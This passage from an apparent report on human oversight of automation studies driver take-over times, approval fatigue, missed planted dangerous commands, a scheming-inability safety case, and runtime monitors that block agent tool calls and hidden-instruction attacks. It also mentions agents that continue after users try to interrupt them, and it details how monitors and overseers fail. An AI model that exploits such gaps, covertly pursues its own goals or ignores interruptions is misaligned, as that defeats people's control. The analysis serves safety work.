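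The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that such a Φ exists. Giving the agent and the person the same reward ensures this, but then the theorem is true by definition. Overman and Bayati propose a shared reward with a penalty for each unsafe action and smaller penalties for asking and overseeing. Somebody still has to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation. For the deletion agent, that would require a list of wanted data, which nobody has. The person also has to weigh these penalties as the formula does. An engineer whose manager counts closed tickets may care more about the time that overseeing takes, and less about a loss that another department will discover next year.

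In their other construction, the person can only trust the agent or shut it down. The researchers assume that the proposed action is worth at least as much to the person as to the agent. This excludes the kind of case where an overseer is needed, such as an agent that values its plan at +10 when the plan is worth −20 to the person.

A weaker result holds if the two rewards are only roughly the same. If each party's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, a change that benefits the agent can reduce the person's total discounted reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, this limit is 40. The penalty for an unsafe action in one of the researchers' experiments was 50, so the weaker guarantee would allow a loss 80% as large as that penalty.

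Even with a shared reward, the two parties can settle into bad habits. The same experiment set the costs of asking and overseeing at 0.1 each. If the agent's next action is certain to be unsafe, and overseeing would prevent it, the shared reward for that step is:

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Asking and overseeing together is by far the best combination. But neither helps without the other, so it is also an equilibrium for the agent to act without asking and the person to trust it without overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that there is a safe equilibrium with as little oversight as possible. They also use a result from earlier work on Markov potential games, which shows that suitable learning methods lead to some equilibrium. These results do not ensure that the parties reach the safe one.

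With these values, the bad equilibrium is fragile, because asking is the better choice once the person oversees more than 0.2% of the time. If the penalty were 1 instead of 50, that threshold would rise to 10%. Bad habits are therefore more likely to persist where attention is burdensome compared with the harm people expect.

In the experiments, the agent and the overseer learned to cooperate. The first experiment used a simulated grid where the researchers had added lava after training the agent to find its way. The simulated overseer could only pick a random safe step, but violations still fell from about 15% to zero. The second used 144 office and household tasks with software tools, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On 30 tasks held back for testing, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and the overseer oversaw 99.8% of them. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

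However, the overseer in these tasks was a second language model. It trained alongside the agent for up to 200 rounds of 16 practice tasks each, and violations lowered the reward it shared with the agent. An engineer who approves deletions may see only a few harmful requests a year, and may never learn which ones they missed. Overman and Bayati leave tests with human overseers to future work.

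## How attentive human supervisors are in practice

Most studies of human overseers have found them far less reliable than the language model in Overman and Bayati's experiment. Researchers have studied human oversight longest in cars that drive themselves part of the time and need a person to take over when the automation reaches its limits. Studies of people who approve the actions of software agents have only recently started to appear.

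### How long drivers take to respond

Take-over time is the time from a warning, or from the moment a hazard appears, to the driver's first action on the brake, the wheel or a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The 520 group averages from these experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

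That standard deviation describes how groups differ, whereas a proof needs to know how slow an individual driver can be. A rough estimate is possible because 14 of the studies reported both a mean and a median, and the mean was typically 12.3% higher. If individual times follow a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, this ratio fixes the spread σ:

mean / median = exp(σ²/2) = 1.123, so σ ≈ 0.48.

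At a mean response time of 2.72 seconds, half of drivers respond within 2.4 seconds, 95% within 5.3 seconds and 99% within 7.4 seconds. About one in 600 needs more than 10 seconds. At 108 km/h, a car travels 82 m in the mean response time and more than 223 m before the slowest 1% of drivers respond.

Even this estimate of the tail is too optimistic, because the averages leave out people who never responded. If 1% of drivers fall asleep or miss the warning, the share who fail a ten-second deadline rises from 0.16% to about 1.2%. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may depend on extreme cases such as a sleeping driver, and that their analysis cannot establish how much warning is safe.

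They also estimated what speeds people up or slows them down. The baseline in their model is an urgent situation with no other traffic, in a car that does not require the driver to watch the road. The driver is looking at something else but has nothing in their hands, and the warning includes a sound.

| Change from the baseline | Estimated mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| Driver holds a device | 2.71 s |
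| Warning has no sound | 2.66 s |
| Driver has to consider other traffic | 2.58 s |
| Driver is not doing a visual task | 1.95 s |
| Warning also vibrates | 1.80 s |
| Situation is not urgent | 3.43 s |

These effects multiply, so a driver holding a phone in traffic who gets a silent warning would take about 4.0 seconds, almost twice the baseline.

The last row shows that take-over time partly reflects choice. When people have more time they use it, for instance to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. In one study with a 60-second countdown, they took 19.8 seconds on average. A slow response to a long warning is therefore weak evidence that the driver could not have been faster. Repeated testing biases the results in the other direction. Most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, and drivers responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over. Someone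 whose car has driven itself without trouble for a year is like a first-time participant.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and finds that drivers' response times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. In 1,143 cases reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds. These were probably test drivers, who expect to intervene, so the figure may be a poor guide to how owners respond. Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed warning time suits everyone, because a short warning gives slow drivers too little time and a very early one can look like a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. A safety proof for such a car would have to assume that the prediction is good, rather than that every driver responds within,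 say, seven seconds.

Some cars give so little warning that even an attentive driver could hardly respond in time. In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles*, two cars prompted the driver to take over an average of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before drifting out of their lane. Both times are shorter than the fastest of the 520 group averages, so a driver could keep these cars in lane only by noticing the problem before the warning.

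### Watching the road without a warning

Partial automation, which steers and brakes but leaves the driver responsible, always requires this kind of unprompted attention. To study how that attention changes as people get used to the technology, researchers from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 volunteers for about a month. Ten cars controlled only their speed and following distance, and the other ten could also stay centred in the lane. At first, the automation had little effect on drivers' engagement. By the end of the month, people using lane centring were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

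Ten drivers are too few for a precise rate, but they became less attentive over time, which is a problem for anyone who wants to justify an attention assumption with a test. A trial on the first day would have found them attentive. In a later study by the same institutions, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month. They answered its attention reminders quickly, but they also learned the timing of the reminders and fitted other activities around them. A driver can satisfy a monitor that checks for a hand on the wheel while thinking about something else.

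Training and pay do not guarantee attention either. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over in such situations. The operator was looking down at a phone streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the impact.

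The car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg. By the estimate above, about 96% of drivers would have started to brake or steer within 5.6 seconds of a warning, although some would have started too late to avoid her. The car gave no earlier warning because its software did not recognise the danger, so the only remaining protection was for the driver to watch the road without being prompted.

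The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It could check afterwards what operators had been doing, but rarely did. Uber was therefore relying on an assumption that its operators paid attention, which it could have tested with its own recordings.

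### How regulators write the assumption down

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways while the driver does something else. It uses two models of a human driver. The better known is the "competent and careful" driver, whose performance the automated system has to match. In the regulation's guidance on cars that cut in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) within 0.6 seconds.

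The regulation does not specify what percentage of drivers perform this well. The model sets a standard for the machine, much like the "reasonable person" standard a court might apply. It would poorly describe someone who has just looked up from a film, who would have to respond within 1.15 seconds to match it. Only about 6% of drivers respond that quickly under the log-normal estimate.

The regulation makes a more modest assumption about the driver. The car has to check regularly that the driver is available. After it asks the driver to take over, it generally has to wait at least ten seconds before it starts to bring itself to a stop. That is enough time for nearly everyone who responds at all, and the regulation does not depend on everyone responding.

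ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, does attach percentages to people. When engineers analyse a possible malfunction, they judge how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how likely the driver or other people involved are to avoid the harm. This last property is controllability. The three factors together determine how rigorous the engineering has to be, on a scale from A to D. For a life-threatening malfunction in an everyday situation, the classes work as follows:

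| Controllability class | Share of people who can usually avoid the harm | Required rigour |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | At least 99% | B |
| C2, normally controllable | At least 90% | C |
| C3, difficult to control | Less than 90% | D (strictest) |

This scheme is attractive because it requires manufacturers to justify relying on drivers. A manufacturer that cannot show that nine in ten drivers would cope has to build the system almost as if none would. However, the evidence can be weak. For C2, the standard's guidance accepts a trial in which all 20 participants cope, which shows with 95% confidence only that more than 86% of drivers would. Establishing 90% at the same confidence requires 29 successes in a row, and establishing 99% requires 299, far more people than most simulator studies recruit.

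The percentages also describe drivers in one situation at one time. If 90% of drivers cope because one in ten never can, the other nine will cope every time. If instead every driver has a 90% chance of coping each time, only about 35% will get through ten such malfunctions unharmed. A proof about long-term use needs an explicit assumption about which case holds.

### How often people catch a dangerous request

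For a software agent, the closest thing to a take-over request is a permission prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

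That figure looks damning, but an approval rate on its own cannot show whether anyone is paying attention. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, and q and r are again the miss rate and the share of good requests refused, then

approval rate = h × q + (1 − h) × (1 − r).

An overseer's approval rate doesn't show whether they read the requests. If 3% of requests are harmful, a perfect overseer approves 97% of all requests. An overseer who refuses 3% at random, without reading any, also approves 97%, but misses 97% of the harmful ones. Telling the two apart requires planting requests that are known to be harmful.

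Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked with the agent in an environment built for the study and knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers refused it, a miss rate of 86.4%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. In the previous section's example of 1,000 requests, the company broke even at a miss rate of 19.8% and would lose about 3,300 at 86.4%.

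Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Those who saw it after 50 or more other prompts refused it about 5% of the time. Part of this drop could be because people who click quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt. Still, the drop is consistent with fatigue, and real users can see far more than 50 prompts in a day.

People may do better in their own work than the testers did. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, and someone who knows a codebase may notice a strange command more easily. Anthropic also sells the automated reviewer that it compared with the testers, so it has a commercial interest in the result. But even if engineers protecting their own files caught four times as large a share of the dangerous commands, they would still miss nearly half.

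The automated reviewer, a classifier that Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts make it possible to work out how the two kinds of review overlap:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding the human testers to the classifier raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. If the testers and the classifier had made mistakes independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, but they caught six. The commands that fooled the classifier seem to have been harder for people as well. Multiplying the two miss rates in a safety argument would give 9.5% as the share of dangerous commands that get past both, but the actual share was 10.4%.

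Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a language model graded the harm.

Many users had already stopped reviewing individual commands. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had set rules to approve some shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. A verifier who assumes that a person approves each action of such an agent would now be wrong about the default settings, however attentive that person is.

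### What changes with experience

Whether long-term users become careless or simply supervise differently is disputed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users.

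Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor actively and step in when it matters. That is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting are grounds for some caution. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting to get better code does show that users are watching, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions they overlook, for the same reason that the approval rate doesn't.

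Someone also has to be there to interrupt. Most turns last less than a minute, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% had grown to more than 45 minutes. One user interviewed for another study described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed picture so far of how people review an agent's finished work. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each reviewed a coding agent's code for six programming tasks. The code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made a visible check fail. In the remaining two, it contained a silent error, which violated a requirement without making any visible check fail. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functions.

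Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore could not find its weak approvals by asking engineers how sure they are.

Beginner programmers resolved 17% of the silent errors, intermediate ones 39% and advanced ones 57%, though the beginner and advanced groups had only six or seven people each. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The type of error mattered more than programming skill, with success rates between 8% and 75% depending on the task. A single miss rate for "engineers who review code" would hide nearly all of this variation.

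### Does supervising make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", which is a deeper problem than poor habits. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare times the machine fails.

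Mitchell and colleagues argue that people fall back on shortcuts when they supervise an agent. It produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and the user has to judge each step while also trying to get a job done. They cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. For effects over months and years, they cite research that links sustained use of AI to lost skills, weaker critical thinking and lower vigilance, as well as early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

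The measurements above support the first part well. Detection fell within a single session, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants accepted code that passed visible checks despite a warning that the checks were incomplete. The evidence for the second part is less direct because it comes from people writing essays with a chatbot rather than checking an agent's commands. Experience with agents made no difference to detection, which does not support the second part, but testing 36 people once could not reveal a gradual decline. Settling the question would require following the same overseers for months and regularly testing them with planted errors.

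Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because people rarely read every detail and an explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer.

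An experiment at Microsoft Research bears out this last concern. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, first watched 12 employees of a technology company supervise an agent that used a web browser. One of nine attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, but the basket contained only two.

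The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people who tried it found errors faster than with the old display, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error. People often justified a wrong verdict by saying that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, a company cannot take faster, more satisfied reviewers as evidence that they miss fewer errors.

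### An untested premise in a published safety case

Developers rely on human oversight in formal safety arguments too. In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm even if it covertly pursued its own goals. One premise was that ordinary workplace oversight prevents all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company. If so, a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to do serious damage.

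Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, object that this premise is "asserted, not demonstrated". The safety case described its support as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short comparison with human employees. Their counterexamples include the trading firm Knight Capital, where ordinary controls failed in 2012 even though nobody was hiding anything. A faulty software update sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

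DeepMind was given the chance to comment on a draft of the review. Its own paper had already acknowledged some of the doubts, including that people might trust an AI system more than a colleague and that the system can act much faster. The paper maintained that the argument would still hold for the near future. That may be right for a model with weak abilities, but the premise about oversight needs its own evidence because it is supposed to hold whatever the model can do. Zhu and Cai (2026) make a more general version of this criticism in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, where they call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

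### Where supervisors do well

People respond much better to a problem when something points it out to them. Zhang and colleagues found that warnings with sound or vibration cut take-over times by about 1.4 seconds compared with visual warnings alone, although only a few studies made the comparison. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants readily recognised faulty code when a visible check failed.

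A visible failure also made people more careful for a while. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent errors when the task came directly after one with a failed check, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is imprecise, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. If the effect is real, most of the extra care disappears after one success.

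Feedback seems to help as well. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent errors they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may account for part of the improvement, since nobody did the second round without feedback. Participants' confidence hardly changed, which suggests that they learned to check more effectively without learning how much they still missed.

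Attention also depends on the kind of decision. The same Claude Code users who refuse 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the agent's plans. Many of those rejections must be about taste or priorities, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people catch, but it does show that users aren't simply approving plans out of habit. Plans come up less often than commands, and they concern something users know about, namely what they want done.

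Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together. They also recommend that companies enforce breaks, rotate reviewers, and have people record their own view before they see the agent's. Companies could also plant known errors in an agent's output, much as Anthropic did in its test environment, and give a reviewer who misses them a rest or more training. If a company planted ten harmful requests a month and acted when an engineer missed five or more, it would act in about 3% of months for an engineer with a 20% miss rate. If the miss rate rose to 50%, it would act in 62% of months. Unlike the other measures, planted errors also provide an estimate of the miss rate, which a safety proof needs.

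### From the road to the office

Attention declines when nothing goes wrong, and this is the finding that most clearly applies to people supervising AI agents. The decline appears in drivers over a month and in testers over a single session, and the mechanism is not specific to driving. A company that tests its approvers in their first week should expect the result to be too favourable, and should repeat the test late in the day and again months later.

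The Tempe crash also illustrates a limitation of agents that ask for help when they are unsure. The car could not warn its operator about a danger it had not recognised, and an agent will not ask about a mistake it is unaware of. Good results for people who respond to warnings, whether on the road or after a failed check, therefore do not show how well people catch errors that trigger no warning.

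Drivers' take-over times mostly do not apply to AI agents. An agent that stops at a permission prompt can wait for days, provided that silence counts as refusal. Reaction time matters when the agent runs without prompts, and the supervisor may then have less time than a driver. A deletion that takes a tenth of a second would finish before even the fastest driver in Zhang and colleagues' data could take over. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists agents that return control only after a consequential action has begun or finished, and agents that continue after the user has tried to interrupt them.

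Methods for monitoring drivers' attention transfer poorly to people supervising AI agents. In a car, a camera can establish that the driver is looking at the road, which is where the hazards are. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded their participants' gaze, heart rate and breathing, and found no reliable sign of whether someone would catch a silent error. People who resolved one spent longer on the task, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, and spent more of that time without typing. But finding an error creates work, so the extra time may partly be a result of having found it. If a monitor required longer reviews, engineers could wait before clicking without reviewing more carefully.

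Driving also requires less specialized knowledge than overseeing an AI agent. Any licensed driver can see that a pedestrian is in the way, but the danger in a command may be obvious only to someone who knows which program reads the file. With agents, the share of people who can control a situation therefore depends much more on who the overseers are, so a company should measure it among the overseers it employs.

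Designers of office AI agents could usefully adopt the way ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, accounts for human behaviour. Under the standard, engineers may rely on people only as far as the evidence supports, and they must use a stricter design when fewer than 90% of people would be able to avoid harm. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers resolved 39% of silent errors. Both rates are far below 90% and would fall into the standard's lowest class, so the designer would have to make the agent safe by other means.

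## What is left of a guarantee when an assumption fails

A careless approval violates H, the assumption that engineers approve a deletion only if they want the data gone. The theorem about the deletion agent is still correct, because it has the form A ⇒ G, and an implication with a false premise is true whether or not G holds. But the company can no longer use the theorem to conclude that its data is safe.

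If engineers wrote the agent by hand and verified it afterwards, it will probably keep behaving as it did before when an assumption fails. A synthesised agent may not, because any behaviour satisfies A ⇒ G once A is false, so the search for a program does not favour good behaviour in that case. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system that has to work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane arrives, a system built only to satisfy the implication may stop serving planes altogether. The specification allows this, even though serving every plane a little more slowly would be far better.

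### Sudden and gradual loss

One violation can be enough to lose everything. Suppose the deletion agent asks for broader access rights and a tired engineer approves. The agent can now bypass the gate, so even data that the engineer would have refused to delete is at risk. If an approval can only ever delete one named item, a careless approval costs at most that item, and the loss grows with the number of mistakes:

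violation of the guarantee ≤ K × violation of the assumption,

where K is the most damage that one unit of violation can do. If the gate rejects any request for more than 10 GB, three careless approvals destroy at most 30 GB of wanted data. The designer can prove this limit from the gate's code without knowing anything about the engineer. The braking example also has a gradual loss, since the rear car hits the front one faster the further the front driver exceeds the assumed limit.

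*Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (2022) builds a similar idea into a logic with five truth values instead of two. For the statement "the engineer always decides correctly", the values correspond to the engineer deciding correctly always, always from some moment on, infinitely often, at least once, and never. The implication from assumption to guarantee is fully true only if the guarantee's truth value is at least as high as the assumption's. So if the engineer eventually stops making mistakes, the agent must eventually stop losing wanted data. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) presents a tool that constructs systems with a related property: finitely many violations of the assumption cause only finitely many violations of the guarantee.

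Neither property limits K, so one mistake could cause a million losses as long as they eventually stop. A more practical property is k-resilience, which Bloem and colleagues describe in their review. A k-resilient system keeps its full guarantee through up to k violations if it then has enough time without violations to recover. Suppose a backup service can find and restore two wrongly deleted files each night, and any others are lost. The company then keeps all its wanted data if the engineer makes at most two mistakes a day, however many that adds up to in a year.

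A designer can also replace the failed assumption. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, search for a weaker assumption that fits what happened and preserves as many guarantees as possible. In one example, a program decides which of two devices may use a shared connection on a chip, assuming that the connection is never locked. An earlier repair method responded to a lock by dropping both this assumption and the rule against granting access while the connection is locked. Assuming instead that the connection always becomes available again preserves all four guarantees. The new method found repairs that kept every original guarantee in its case studies.

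For the deletion agent, "the engineer answers within the hour" could similarly become "the engineer always comes back eventually", which still ensures that someone deals with each request. But an assumption that preserves the guarantees may still be false of the engineer. Georgescu and colleagues warn that designers may choose an assumption because it makes a controller possible, not because it describes the controller's surroundings.

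### Checking an assumption during operation

A runtime monitor can detect some failures before they cause harm. It works in four steps:

1. The designer chooses signals that the program can observe, such as the account that sent an approval and the time it took.
2. After each event, the monitor checks whether the signals still fit the assumption.
3. If they don't, it reports which assumption failed.
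4. It switches to a fallback action that is safe without that assumption. The deletion agent could cancel all open approvals and stop deleting.

The need for observable signals affects which assumption to use. Seshia and colleagues accept that designers may need a stronger assumption than the weakest one so that a program can check it efficiently and explain a failure to a human operator. The signals can also be misleading. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, point out that software often receives its inputs through a library that changes their format. They therefore prove before deployment that the monitor's alarms correspond to real violations.

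*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to compute the monitor automatically. Its example is an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the plane's heading and its distance from the centre line, and a controller steers using these estimates. The plane must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. The network is too complex to verify, so the researchers left it out and computed the weakest assumption about its estimates under which the plane stays within these limits.

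The resulting monitor works without access to the plane's true position because the model specifies where the plane starts and how it responds to each command. In the coarsest version, once the plane has turned right from the centre line, the monitor accepts only estimates that make the plane turn left next, and aborts after any other estimate. This monitor has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and plane. In the finest version, the monitor has 301 states and the model has 92,709, and the computation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

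The researchers then estimated the network's error rates from 11,108 images and put them into a probabilistic model. The monitored plane never broke either rule. However, the probability of an abort approached 1 as the runs got longer, more slowly with the more accurate of two networks. Stopping at the first violation generally has this effect. If each step has a 0.1% chance of violating the assumption, half of all runs end within about 700 steps.

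The same procedure produces a useless monitor when applied to H. The monitor can observe the engineer's clicks but not their wishes. Any sequence that includes an approval could have come from an engineer who wanted to keep the data, so the computed assumption forbids every approval. Nothing connects clicks to wishes the way known physics connects steering commands to the plane's position.

A monitor that cannot determine whether an assumption holds may still be able to estimate the probability that it does. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) gives each assumption its own monitor, calibrates it, and combines the results. Calibration means that when a monitor reports 90%, the assumption holds about 90% of the time. For a car climbing a hill, the combined confidence differed from the actual frequency of safe outcomes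 by 13 percentage points on average, compared with 24 and 29 points for the separate monitors. For an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, the combined monitor was off by 11 points, no better than the more accurate of its two separate monitors.

To calibrate such a monitor for an engineer, a company needs cases in which it knows whether the assumption held. It can get these by planting requests. Ruchkin and colleagues also require that a failed assumption usually lead to an unsafe outcome. The assumption that the engineer reads every request does not meet this condition. If 1% of requests are harmful and the monitor raises an alarm each time the engineer approves one without reading it, 99% of the alarms will be for harmless requests.

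### Contracts for language-model agents

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present ContrAgent, which monitors the tool calls of language-model agents. Each contract pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee about its actions. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service provides valid authorisation data, and the guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. At every point in a run, a contract has one of three values:

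- Idle: the assumption has failed, and nothing that happens later can change that.
- Fail: the agent has irreparably broken the guarantee, and the assumption has not failed in this way.
- Active: neither has happened, although the agent may still have something left to do.

Separating failed assumptions from failures by the agent helps a company decide what to fix. If the authorisation data was wrong, retraining the agent will not help. In live use, the monitor rejects an event that causes either kind of failure, so the agent is still restricted when an assumption fails. A contract can also redirect a forbidden call to a safer alternative or pass it to a person.

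Xiao and colleagues tested the monitor on customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking and hotels. Company policy permitted some of the tasks and forbade others:

| Safeguard | Forbidden tasks prevented | Permitted tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 91% |
| Rules in the agent's prompt | 94% | 64% |
| Second language model judges each call | 98% | 24% |
| ContrAgent | 98% | 90% |

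With a weaker language model, the prompt prevented only 45% of forbidden tasks, but ContrAgent still prevented 98%. The researchers also replayed recorded attacks in which emails or web content contained hidden instructions for the agent. Across 22 models, ContrAgent reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Most of the attacks it missed involved no malicious tool call, so it had nothing to block. The contracts also had coverage gaps in other recordings, where they detected only about 75% of the runs that broke a rule.

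These are good results for rules about the agent, but they provide little evidence about assumptions concerning overseers. ContrAgent's conditions refer to things like tool results, permissions, the text of inputs, counts and elapsed time. A contract could therefore require an approval to come from an authorised account at least ten seconds after the request, but not require the engineer to have understood the request.

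### What a monitor misses or detects too late

A response time of two seconds can show that an engineer did not read a long request, but neither a slower response nor gaze tracking can show that they read it carefully.

Patterns over many responses may be more informative than a single response. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* cites evidence that variable response times predict lapses of attention better than fast or slow ones. A monitor could therefore divide the standard deviation of an engineer's recent response times by their mean and raise an alarm when the ratio increases. The monitor's next step also matters, because in the researchers' pilot data, telling people to focus when they seemed inattentive sometimes made them angry.

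When people are insincere, or approve something they don't want, the failure is even harder to detect. An engineer who wants to harm the company may read every request carefully and answer at a steady pace. Someone who approves a deletion by mistake may reveal the mistake only by asking for the file back, perhaps weeks later.

A monitor can prevent harm only if it detects a violation and switches to the fallback action before the harm becomes permanent. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) describes controllers that call a human operator as soon as they foresee a violation, so that the operator has enough time to respond. This helps only with violations that the controller can foresee. Even when a violation appears in the log, the monitor may detect it late. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor sometimes reports a violation after it has become inevitable, and that withholding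 a tool's result from the agent does not undo what the tool did.

### Replacing "always" with a rate

Since monitoring can't ensure that an overseer catches every harmful request, a realistic guarantee has to use a miss rate. Suppose each of 10,000 requests has a 1% chance of being harmful, and the engineer misses 5% of harmful requests. Each request then has a 0.05% chance of being harmful and getting through. The expected number of harmful deletions is

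10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5,

and if the requests are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^10,000 ≈ 99.3%.

Halving the miss rate halves the expected harm. But a guarantee that nothing harmful gets through is very likely to fail at either rate, because even at 2.5% the chance of at least one harmful deletion is 92%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the engineer could miss only about one harmful request in 10,000. Demonstrating that miss rate with 95% confidence would require the engineer to catch every one of about 30,000 planted harmful requests.

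### Misses that come together

Fatigue undermines this calculation because a tired engineer is likely to miss several harmful requests in a row. Suppose the engineer is alert on 90% of days and misses 1% of harmful requests, but is tired on the other 10% and misses 41%. The average is still 5%. On a day with ten harmful requests, the chances are:

| | Independent misses | Misses depend on fatigue |
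|---|---|---|
| Expected misses | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least one miss | 40% | 19% |
| Three or more misses | 1.2% | 8.5% |

Fatigue makes a day without mistakes more likely, but it makes a very bad day about seven times as likely. A backup service that can restore two files a night would therefore fail much more often than expected from the average miss rate.

Misses can also cluster within seconds. According to *Effects of the Interaction Between Time-on-Task and Task Load on Response Lapses*, lapses in performance typically last between 0.5 and 15 seconds. An engineer who approves a request every two seconds could approve seven requests during one long lapse.

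Studies disagree about how much fatigue affects experts. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a study in which radiologists were worse at detecting fractures at the end of a day's work, but notes that older studies disagreed about chest X-rays. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that overall accuracy rose over time in a large clinical study, with fewer false alarms. The experts in that study chose their own pace and breaks, which an engineer with a constant stream of requests may not be able to do.

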